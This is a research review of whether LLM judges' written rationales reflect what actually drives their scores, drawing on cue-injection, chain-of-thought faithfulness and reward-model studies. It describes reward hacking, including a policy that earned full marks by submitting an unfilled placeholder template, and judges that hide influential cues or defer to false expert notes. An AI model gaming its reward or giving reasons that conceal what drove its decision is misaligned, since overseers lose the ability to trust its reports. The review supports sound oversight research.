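# Do AI judges' written reasons show what drives their scores?

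## What do judges' written reasons promise, and what would make them true?

A generative judge is a language model that reads a question and one or more candidate answers, writes out reasons, and ends with a score or a choice. The score or choice is called the verdict, and the written reasons are called the rationale, or critique. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots, filter training data, and train other models. In training, the judge's grade serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A judge used this way is called a generative reward model, and the model being trained is called the policy.

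Many researchers expect generative judges to make training easier to oversee because anyone can read their reasons. If a policy has learned to earn high grades without doing good work, the judge's critiques should show how. Whether they do depends on how closely the written reasons reflect what drove the grade.

### From prompt to verdict

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for comparing two answers. The judge receives a prompt x and two responses, y_a and y_b, and generates a judgment o, which discusses their merits in ordinary prose. A fixed parsing rule f then extracts the verdict f(o), which is either a or b. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a judge called Con-J whose output has a "rationale" field for a step-by-step explanation and a "better_answer" field for the choice.

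Some judges grade one response at a time and write a number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that checks a mathematical answer step by step, then uses the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes" as the reward. Another system samples several judgments and takes the majority verdict. Increasingly, judges also work from a rubric, a list of criteria that people or models have written beforehand.

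In all of these designs, the policy's reward comes from the judge's verdict, and the written reasons go unread unless someone chooses to look at them. Lai and colleagues point out that the judge's own training usually ignores the reasons too. The standard recipe gives the judge a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise, whatever reasons it wrote, so nothing in that recipe directly rewards the judge for explaining its verdict accurately.

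The older alternative is a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. Its builders take a language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a small network that maps a question q and an answer a to a score r(q, a). They train it on pairs in which people preferred one answer, a⁺, to another, a⁻. The training maximises the probability that the model assigns to the human choice, σ(r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Ye and colleagues warn that if the preferred answers in the data happen to be longer, the model will probably favour long answers, and its scores will not show why.

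Training a policy against either kind of reward model can lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. This happens because every reward model only approximates what its designers want, and training reinforces whatever raises the reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A policy trained against a scalar model that overvalues length learns to pad its answers. Generative judges can be exploited too. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model to propose scientific ideas and had a judge compare each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to output an unfilled template with a placeholder for the idea. The judge filled in the missing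 idea from the abstract, found that it matched, and gave full marks. Average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to almost 1.0 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the trick by reading samples that had earned the full reward.

### The case for readable reasons

An auditor who suspects a hack in a scalar model has little evidence to work with. *IR³* (2026), which proposes a method for decomposing such models, notes that it remains unclear which features and shortcuts drive their high scores. A generative judge seems to solve this problem. Ye and colleagues make the boldest claim, concluding that "we can spot any possible errors made by Con-J" because people or another trusted system can read its explanations. *RM-R1* (2025) reports, from qualitative analyses, that its judges learn to follow their own criteria faithfully, and *R3* (2025)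 presents its reasoned scores as a way to make reward models more transparent and trustworthy. Liu and colleagues say that explicit criteria make a reward mechanism easier to audit.

The strongest version of the argument is that written reasons should reveal exploits, because an exploit works only if it raises the score and the judge writes reasons for every score. Over thousands of exploited outputs, the same oddity should recur in the critiques, such as praise for padding or credit for work that is not there. A person or a second model can search the critiques for that pattern during training, without inspecting the network's internals. The placeholder case makes this look realistic, because a critique that discussed the merits of a scientific idea would have been hard to miss when the response contained no idea.

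Writing reasons may also improve the judge's verdicts. Ye and colleagues altered a set of mathematics problems so that the better answers carried an irrelevant feature, either a certain format or extra verbiage, then tested judges on pairs where the worse answer had that feature. Once the altered share of the training data passed about a fifth for format or a third for verbiage, judges trained to write rationales did significantly better than judges trained without them. This result favours generative judges, but it concerns the quality of their verdicts. A judge can become more accurate without its reasons revealing any more about what drives the verdicts it still gets wrong.

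Surveys of the field are more guarded. Wu calls generative judges' rationales promising but says that their interpretability remains limited, and asks for more work on their consistency, reliability and faithfulness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) looks at studies that credit self-explanation with making LLM judges more transparent, and finds that none examined whether the explanations were faithful. Some checked coherence or stability, and others did not evaluate the explanations at all. *RubricBench* (2026) says that without explicit constraints, generative judges often fabricate critiques to justify biased judgments. Liu and colleagues are optimistic about rubrics but say that a rubric with an important omission can yield a misleading reward even when the feedback reads fluently.

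### Four ways for a rationale to be good

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing four properties. A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, consistent if it supports the verdict it accompanies, correct if it gives the reasons a good judge ought to have, and faithful if it names the verdict's actual drivers. A driver is a feature of the input that changes the verdict when it alone is changed. A careful reader who knows the subject can assess the first three properties by reading, but establishing faithfulness takes an experiment because it is a fact about the judge's behaviour. The most direct experiment is a counterfactual edit, in which the experimenter changes one feature of a response, holds everything else fixed, and has the judge grade it again.

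An invented example shows how much these can differ. A user asks, "My sourdough starter has pink streaks. Can I still bake with it?" Response A reads: "No. Pink streaks are a sign of harmful bacteria. Throw it out, wash the jar and start again. Reviewed by a food safety specialist." Response B reads: "Yes, just scoop off the pink part and feed it as usual." The judge picks A and explains that A recognises the contamination and gives safe advice, while B could make the user ill.

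That rationale is plausible, fits the verdict, and gives the reasons a good judge should have. Suppose an experimenter moves the line about the specialist from A to B, changing nothing else, and the judge picks B. The experimenter then restores the line to A but swaps the two pieces of advice, so that A recommends scooping, and the judge still picks A. The line about the specialist drove the verdict, and the advice made no difference. The rationale was unfaithful because it never mentioned that line, even though every sentence in it was true. A policy trained against this judge would learn to claim expert review in every answer, but as long as its advice was also sound, an auditor reading the critiques would see only sensible remarks about food safety.

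In real judges, some of these properties do not improve together. Ye and colleagues took five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgments, and had GPT-4o rate their rationales. With more training, the rationales became more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. The researchers suspect this is because the training signal depends only on which answer the judge chooses. In one of their examples, soldiers have five days to build a 2,000-metre line and have averaged 350 metres a day for the first three. The first answer makes an arithmetic error and gives 700 metres a day for the remaining two days, while the second correctly gives 475. Con-J correctly chose the second, but its rationale does not explain that choice. It describes the first answer as "straightforward and accurate" and the second as slightly simplified in expression, and does not mention the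 arithmetic error.

Plausibility is a particularly weak guide. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested whether LLM judges can vet explanations that models had written for denied requests. Three judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, and they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings barely tracked the explanations' fidelity, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Having a second model check the critiques, as the auditability argument proposes, therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

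Correctness and faithfulness are the hardest pair to keep apart, partly because the literature uses the words loosely. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who is distressed about a failed presentation. The judge rightly prefers the kinder of two replies but explains that its bullet points make it easier to scan. They call this spurious correctness. Their "reasoning fidelity" measures agreement with a reference rationale, which is what this report calls correctness. But if the judge does reward bullet points, its rationale is faithful and shows an auditor what the policy is about to exploit. An incorrect but faithful reason is therefore more useful for catching reward hacking than a correct reason that didn't affect the score.

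### What earlier work found about models' explanations

Doubts about whether language models explain themselves faithfully go back at least to 2023. That year, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards it, but their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short at various points and asked it to answer from what was left. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Chen and colleagues ran hint experiments on newer reasoning models in 2025 and, according to *Faithful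 or Fabricated?* (2026), found that the models seldom revealed hints that had clearly influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 frontier models without planted hints. It used 4,834 pairs of reversed questions ("Is X south of Y?", "Is Y south of X?") and looked for systematic cases where a model reasoned to the same answer both times. The rate ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The lowest rate is encouraging, but it comes from factual questions, and Arcuschin and colleagues say that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computation.

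### When the reasons are written, and where

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on what precedes it. If the score comes first, no later sentence can have affected it. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the model commits to a score and then generates reasoning to justify it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge whose output lists a label and then a reason. If the model writes the fields in that order, the reason cannot have affected the label.

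Putting the rationale first allows the reasons to shape the verdict but does not guarantee that they do. Lanham and colleagues stress that reasoning sampled before the answer does not necessarily cause it, since the model may have settled on a conclusion before writing anything. In that case the rationale is a post-hoc rationalization, meaning plausible reasons written for a verdict reached on other grounds. A rationale written after the verdict can in principle still be faithful, as when someone decides in an instant and then accurately reports why, though the order does change how many ways the account can go wrong.

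Reasoning models produce a long reasoning trace, which users often never see, before they give an answer and a short rationale. The trace and the rationale can disagree. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models different types of hints and compared their traces with their visible answers. Divergence rates ranged from 38.7% for sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, to 72.2% for hints it labels "consistency". *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' traces, which reliably changed the answers. When the inserted thought was extreme, the models almost never mentioned it afterwards. An auditor who has only the rationale may therefore lack the passage that mattered, and evidence about traces does not necessarily apply to rationales.

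### Why judging may be a harder case

In arithmetic, the steps constrain the result. Anyone who accepts that 950 metres remain and two days are left has to accept 475 metres a day. Judging seldom works like that. Liu and colleagues note that the same answer may need to be evaluated for correctness, usefulness, conciseness, safety or user preference, depending on the task, with no single fixed standard. If one condolence letter is warmer and another is shorter, a judge can describe both accurately and then choose either. The choice depends on how much each quality counts, and a rationale can omit this without any visible gap in the argument.

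The method for building Con-J depends on this freedom. When repeated sampling produces verdicts for only one side, Ye and colleagues tell the model which answer is better and ask it to write a matching judgment. They do this once with the correct hint and once with the wrong one, so they get a rationale for each verdict. When a model can argue for either answer on request, the quality of its argument gives readers little reason to think the argument determined the verdict.

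It also deprives researchers of a convenient test. Arcuschin and colleagues could fault Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning because its answers contradicted each other. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, the model compared hemispheres and answered no. When asked the reverse, it answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little between continents. The same kind of test would expose a judge that favours whichever response comes first, since swapping the order reverses its choice. But a judge can favour warmth in one comparison and brevity in the next without contradicting itself.

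It is uncertain how much the lack of a checkable answer matters. In the truncation experiments, the two tasks on which models relied most on their reasoning both involved logic, and Lanham and colleagues wondered whether this was because the answer more clearly had to follow from the steps. They then found that faithfulness also varied with the model, which counts somewhat against the idea. They also suggested that models rely on written reasoning when they cannot do the task without it. If so, a judge that can choose well without a rationale may not rely on the one it writes. On the unaltered test sets in the doctored-mathematics experiment, Con-J did about as well when trained to give its choice with no rationale. Ye and colleagues think this may be because the answers under review already contained worked reasoning, so the result might not hold for other kinds of judging.

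## Do judges mention the irrelevant cues that change their verdicts?

A judge can weigh an answer's merits in so many ways that its written reasons rarely show whether something irrelevant changed its verdict. To test this, researchers add a cue, a piece of information with no bearing on quality, check whether it changes the verdict, and then look for a mention of it in the written reasons.

### How a cue-injection experiment works

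Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran a simple version of this experiment. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, they added made-up labels dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. The judge picked the better answer and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels, changed nothing else, and asked again. A judge that ignores the labels should pick the same answer both times.

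The swap matters because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. GPT-4o chose the first story in 61 of 100 LitBench pairs even when the label dated that story to 1950, and in 77 when the label said 2025. Only the difference of 16 pairs is evidence that the label affected its choices.

The experiment measures the verdict shift rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the labels swap, and the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of rationales that mention the label. Suppose a judge sees ten pairs twice, with the labels swapped the second time. It picks the first answer seven times when that answer is labeled "new" and four times when it is labeled "old". If only three verdicts change, the verdict shift rate is 30%. The judge has written 20 rationales, so if one of them mentions the label, the acknowledgment rate is 5%.

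That is how Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate, both in this paper and in a larger one from 2026. Their tables instead report the difference between the two rates at which the judge picked the first answer. The two numbers can differ because flips in opposite directions cancel. In the ten-pair example, the counts would also be seven and four if five pairs flipped towards the new answer and two flipped towards the old one. Seven of the ten verdicts would then have changed, but the difference would still be 30 points.

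The number of changed verdicts can be much larger than the net shift. On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72 times out of 100 when it was labelled "new" and 42 times when it was labelled "old". The published shift of 30 points could reflect anywhere from 30 to 86 changed verdicts. A large net shift is still good evidence that a label matters, since at least that many verdicts must have changed. But a net shift near zero is much weaker evidence that a label doesn't matter, because the label could push the judge one way on some questions and the other way on the rest.

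### Six judges and six kinds of label

The larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B on the same two datasets, again with 100 pairs from each. Besides dates, the labels gave each answer a source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or described its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The GPT-4o figures for dates match those in the earlier paper exactly, so the two papers probably share data and shouldn't count as independent replications.

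These are some of the results, with positive shifts favouring the label named first:

| Judge and dataset | Labels | Net shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | new / old | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LitBench | new / old | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ELI5 | new / old | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, LitBench | new / old | 29 | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ELI5 | new / old | 37 | 46% |
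| Gemma-3-27B, LitBench | new / old | 31 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, LitBench | human / language model | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, LitBench | educated / uneducated | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LitBench | educated / uneducated | 65 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, ELI5 | Black / white | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku was the most extreme case. Its choice followed the date label in at least 71 of 100 pairs of stories, but none of its 200 critiques mentioned a date. GPT-4o's shift on ELI5 was smaller, and its reasons didn't mention the cue either. It also favoured "expert" answers over those of unknown origin by 18 points on ELI5, again without mentioning the label.

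Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B often mentioned dates when judging factual answers from ELI5, yet the dates still shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points. Such mentions could help an auditor detect the influence, but they nearly disappeared when the same judges evaluated fiction from LitBench, while the shifts stayed about as large. Across all judges and labels, the average shift was 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the average acknowledgment rate fell from 10% to 2%. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a recent date is an acceptable reason to prefer a factual answer, because knowledge gets updated, whereas few critics would praise a story for being recent.

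The ethnicity labels produced the opposite mismatch. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its ELI5 rationales, but its verdicts had a net shift of only three points. It may have dismissed the label, or the label may have moved individual verdicts in opposite directions that cancelled out. The acknowledgment rate doesn't show which happened, because it counts rationales that reject the label as well as those that rely on it. Gender labels had small and inconsistent effects, and no judge mentioned them.

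The acknowledgment rate also covers every rationale, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. Qwen3-235B's 57% could therefore include most of the verdicts that the date changed, or few of them. Neither paper gives the rate among changed verdicts alone, which an auditor would want, although if the overall rate is zero, that rate must be zero too. The papers also don't describe how they classified the rationales.

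The prompt may also have discouraged judges from mentioning the cues. It asked for a "brief explanation" and told the ELI5 judges to consider correctness and clarity, which left little room for a remark about dates. The answer format listed the chosen response before the reason, so the reasons may have come too late to affect the verdicts. Leaving out a cue plainly hides it from the reader, but under these conditions it is harder to tell whether the omission shows that the reasons were made up afterwards.

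### Telling judges what a score will lead to

A cue can be unrelated to the answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied what they told judges would happen to the model under review. Three judges marked 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, ranging from safe answers and refusals to overtly harmful ones. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

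Each judge judged every response under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. The second version warned that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, and the third warned that they would be permanently withdrawn. The fourth said that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users.

All three messages made the judges somewhat more lenient. Averaged over two sets of safety prompts, HarmBench and WildGuard, the share of responses marked unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the message. The largest shift in those two sets came from the distilled DeepSeek model on subtly harmful HarmBench responses. It marked 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with one of the messages, a drop of 9.8 points.

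The paper's abstract attributes that drop to threats of retraining or withdrawal, but the results table lists it under the promise of wider deployment, where the researchers had expected judges to become stricter. The same judge's rate on those responses fell by 7.1 points under the threat of retraining and only 2.3 under the threat of withdrawal. The judges therefore don't seem to have simply been sparing a model from punishment. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any talk of high stakes may trigger a trained habit of avoiding conflict.

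Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but this also overstates how uniform the leniency is, because the count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions, all three judges marked more refusals unsafe when told about consequences. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 55% to 66.3% under the threat of withdrawal.

Gupta and colleagues searched for mentions of the consequences in the reasoning traces of the distilled DeepSeek model, the only one of the three judges that produced any. They looked for language about retraining, withdrawal, deployment and stakes, and for phrases that suggest strategic caution. They report no matches in 4,560 traces. If this is right, a cue can go unmentioned in the long trace as well as in the short rationale, and an auditor gains little by asking for the trace.

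Two details cast doubt on that zero. The paper's results for this judge under the three messages total 3,460 judgments, about 1,100 fewer than the reported number of traces searched. The search terms also included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Thousands of traces about harmful requests ought to contain a few of those words by chance, so an exact zero may point to a fault in the search. Someone would need to read a sample of the traces to find out.

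### Which cues still move the judges of 2026?

Most of the judges described so far date from 2024 or 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) compares two older judges with five current ones. It uses material from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases, and gives every judge the same instructions, including to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

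The study also accounts for chance better than the label experiments do. A judge may change its verdict when given the same comparison again, so Lukassen and colleagues sent each original comparison twice and subtracted the changes due to repetition. If 26 of 100 verdicts change with a cue and 10 change on a plain repeat, the excess is 16. They call a cue a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess is above five.

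The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts:

| Change to the comparison | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Note claims most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Worse answer credited to a stronger model | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
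| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 38 | 35 | 29 | 31 | 35 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 | 26 | 31 | 35 | 29 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 10 |

Position bias, the best-known weakness of LLM judges, has almost disappeared. None of the five current judges meets the threshold for bias from answer order, a claimed majority or a famous model's name. Notes about an assistant's gender, ethnicity or religion also hardly change their verdicts. Tone, citations and padding still do. Padding and citations made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to favour an answer, but they make the 2026 judges less likely to. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer 77 percentage points less often when that answer was given an emotional tone.

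During training, a policy normally can't write labels into the judge's prompt, but it controls the tone, length and citations of its own answers. It could therefore learn to exploit the surviving cues, or at least to avoid them.

It is less clear that these cues are irrelevant. One of the "angry" answers to a maths problem opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a judge could reasonably mark that down as poor work. GPT-4-Turbo invented the citations, and one has Nelson Mandela commenting on a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting an answer's tone may also change its clarity, and that only a test with real citations could show whether judges are wrong to penalise citations. Their study did not include labels for date or education, so it does not show whether a claim that a story dates from 1950 would still sway a current judge.

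The study is mainly about typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no reasons. All eight that the researchers tested had a position bias, despite the instruction to ignore order. When the prompt included a claim that a majority favored one option, the two models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with six for Qwen3.8-27B itself, which wrote an explanation first. Writing reasons might have helped, but the decision models also differ from Qwen3.8-27B in their fine-tuning and in how they receive the question, and the study can't separate these causes.

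Judges that resist one kind of outside opinion may still be swayed by another. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system completed a task. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict without any cue, then added a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

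The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset, even though the judges could gather decisive evidence themselves. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated successfully and scored the work 0.99. With the note added, it made the same check but gave 0.70 and failed the run.

In further tests with Sonnet 4.6, the effect depended on what the note asserted. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. Claims attributed to a domain expert moved the judge most, and those attributed to an earlier LLM judge moved it least. An expert's finding is at least a kind of evidence, unlike an answer's popularity, and this may partly explain why it moved the judge more. The judge should still give more weight to a direct check of the database.

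### Do newer judges mention the cues?

There appears to be no published acknowledgment rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or the other judges in the October comparison. Their rates can't be assumed to match the zeros from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, or to be higher because the judges are newer. The judges did write explanations, and Lukassen and colleagues print one that Sonnet 5.5 wrote after being told that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. It mentions the claim, explains that popularity doesn't measure accuracy, and chooses the better answer. An auditor would hope for this behaviour, but this is a single reply in which the cue didn't change the verdict. Replies in which it did would be more informative.

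Brown and colleagues come closer to such cases. They had another model compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note. In 67% of the harmful changes for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. A reader of the full record could notice that the verdict contradicts the judge's findings, which is a much better clue than Claude 3 Haiku's rationales gave about dates. But this classification covers how the judge went wrong, and a judge could defer to a note without citing it.

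*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) provides the nearest thing to an acknowledgment rate for 2026 judges. It searched some rationales for keywords about citation-like displays in the answers. In the audited subsets of two question sets, HotpotQA and FinQA, every rationale from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the display when the answer containing it won. This is far above the near-zero rates for author and date labels, but a citation is part of the answer, so a judge has an obvious reason to discuss it. A keyword match also can't show that the display decided the verdict. When the judges declared a tie on the HotpotQA pairs, GPT-5.5 still mentioned the display in 96.5% of its rationales and Sonnet 4.6 in 40.1%.

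## Does leaving out a cue mean the reasons were made up afterwards?

A date label can change a judge's verdict even when the rationale mentions only clarity and style. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such an omission doesn't prove the judge followed the label and then invented its reasons. They studied chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer, and they think researchers have confused unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning.

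### The incompleteness objection

A language model produces its answer through a huge number of parallel operations, so an explanation written one sentence after another has to leave things out. Suppose a teacher gives an essay a B and writes "thin evidence in the second half", without adding that the handwriting annoyed him. If the thin evidence did lower the grade, his comment is incomplete, but he didn't make it up.

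Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions, then added a hint pointing to an option the model had not chosen. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought did not acknowledge the hint at least about 80% of the time, and almost never did for metadata and black squares.

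They then tested whether the chains that didn't mention the cue affected the answer. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots to see if the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B with black squares as the cue, it changed in 58 of 95 cases on one set of science questions. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor's hint, it changed in none of 83 cases on questions that need several steps of general knowledge. In another test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. This test is lenient, because one such step is enough for the whole chain to count as faithful.

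Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the written reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. Let x be the question and c the reasoning written without a hint, and let x_h and c_h be the same things with the hint. If p(x, c) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then averaging over questions gives:

- direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
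- indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the model wrote while it could see the hint. They used only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint had changed the reasoning, which then influenced the answer. In one example, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay unobstructed, which led it to the hinted option.

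This is good evidence that a text can omit a cue without being a post-hoc rationalization. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints, which gave the answer away, but smaller for black squares. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, had a negative indirect effect with metadata hints, so its reasoning slightly reduced the hint's influence.

### Would more samples fill the gap?

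If models omit hints for lack of room, more attempts should eventually produce a mention. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k chains is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For metadata and black squares, extra samples made little difference to the small models.

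I would not put much weight on the 0.9, if only because this measure rises with k whenever mentions occur at all. [...]

A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would score about 0.89 at k = 16. The language model that detected the mentions was also unreliable. On 100 hand-labelled chains, it flagged 14 mentions, of which five were real, and missed 11 others. It therefore wrongly flagged nine of the 84 chains that didn't mention the hint. If it made errors at that rate throughout, it would find at least one false mention in 16 such chains about 84% of the time. The flat results for the other hints show that errors weren't that common everywhere, but they could be concentrated on the professor's hint, which a model can repeat without relying on it. The dots and forgetting tests are less vulnerable to these errors, because Zaman and Srivastava repeated them on chains with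 no hint words and got similar results.

### What carries over to judges

Judges in the label experiments also had to keep their reasons brief, so they may have left out the label for lack of room. Low acknowledgment rates therefore don't by themselves show that the judges invented their reasons. A label could also affect the score by shaping the judge's reasons. For example, a judge told that a story dates from 1950 might find its prose old-fashioned, say so, and mark it down for that.

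The mediation result is harder to apply here because the judges in those experiments gave their choice before their reasons. The evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions with right answers rather than comparisons of quality.

Calling a rationale "incomplete" also understates the problem when the missing item decided the result. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses a stricter standard, taken from the ERASER benchmark. Under this standard, the features an explanation highlights must be enough to reproduce the prediction, and they must include all the features that matter. A rationale that omits a decisive date label fails the second requirement even if everything in it is true.

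The distinction matters less to someone looking for reward hacking, because an incomplete critique can hide an exploit just as well as an invented critique can. The objection does suggest sampling several critiques of the same output and searching all of them. On this evidence, that would help most with cues a model sometimes mentions, such as an expert's opinion.

### Reasons that change with the label

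There would be better evidence that a judge made up its reasons afterwards if they changed to suit a label while its verdict stayed the same. Imagine two summaries of an article about tides. With no labels, a judge prefers the first because it "explains the causes more fully". When a label attributes the second to old extraction software, the judge still prefers the first, but now complains that the second "reads like stitched-together sentences". When the labels are swapped, so that the first is attributed to the software, the judge drops that complaint and praises the first for "staying close to the source". The texts never changed, so the new descriptions must have come from the labels.

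*Faithful or Fabricated?* tries to measure this. Its dataset has 1,000 summaries of documents on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. Most of the experiments compare two summaries by the same language model, so that neither should be much better. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges were five open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, small by current standards, and they saw the pairs under five conditions:

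- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary carries the label "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning.
- Flip: the labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible badges that say nothing about quality.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides under Flip, then sees the Truth labels and may revise.

"Truth" is a loose name for the same-model pairs, because a language model wrote both summaries. The researchers call a change in verdicts "outcome anchoring" and a change in the reasons "rationale anchoring".

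The table shows how often each judge chose candidate 1, out of 1,000 comparisons, when prompted only for a verdict and a short explanation. Candidate 1 has the "LLM" label under Truth, and candidate 2 has it under Flip.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
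| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts. Under Flip, all five judges moved towards candidate 1, whereas a judge that favoured whichever candidate was labelled "LLM" should have moved towards candidate 2. The paper describes this result inconsistently, as negligible anchoring in the main text and strong anchoring in an appendix. The numbers fit a judge that responds to the presence of labels better than one that responds to their content.

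Under Reveal-After, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The study has no control in which the judge simply decides again, so some of these changes may have happened because the judges readily revise whenever someone returns with new information.

Other studies also find that labels can change verdicts, though not always in the expected direction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) labelled identical material as either the judge's own or another model's, and the labels shifted the scores. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Showing the names made judges slightly less likely to favour their own answers.

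### Did the reasons follow the labels?

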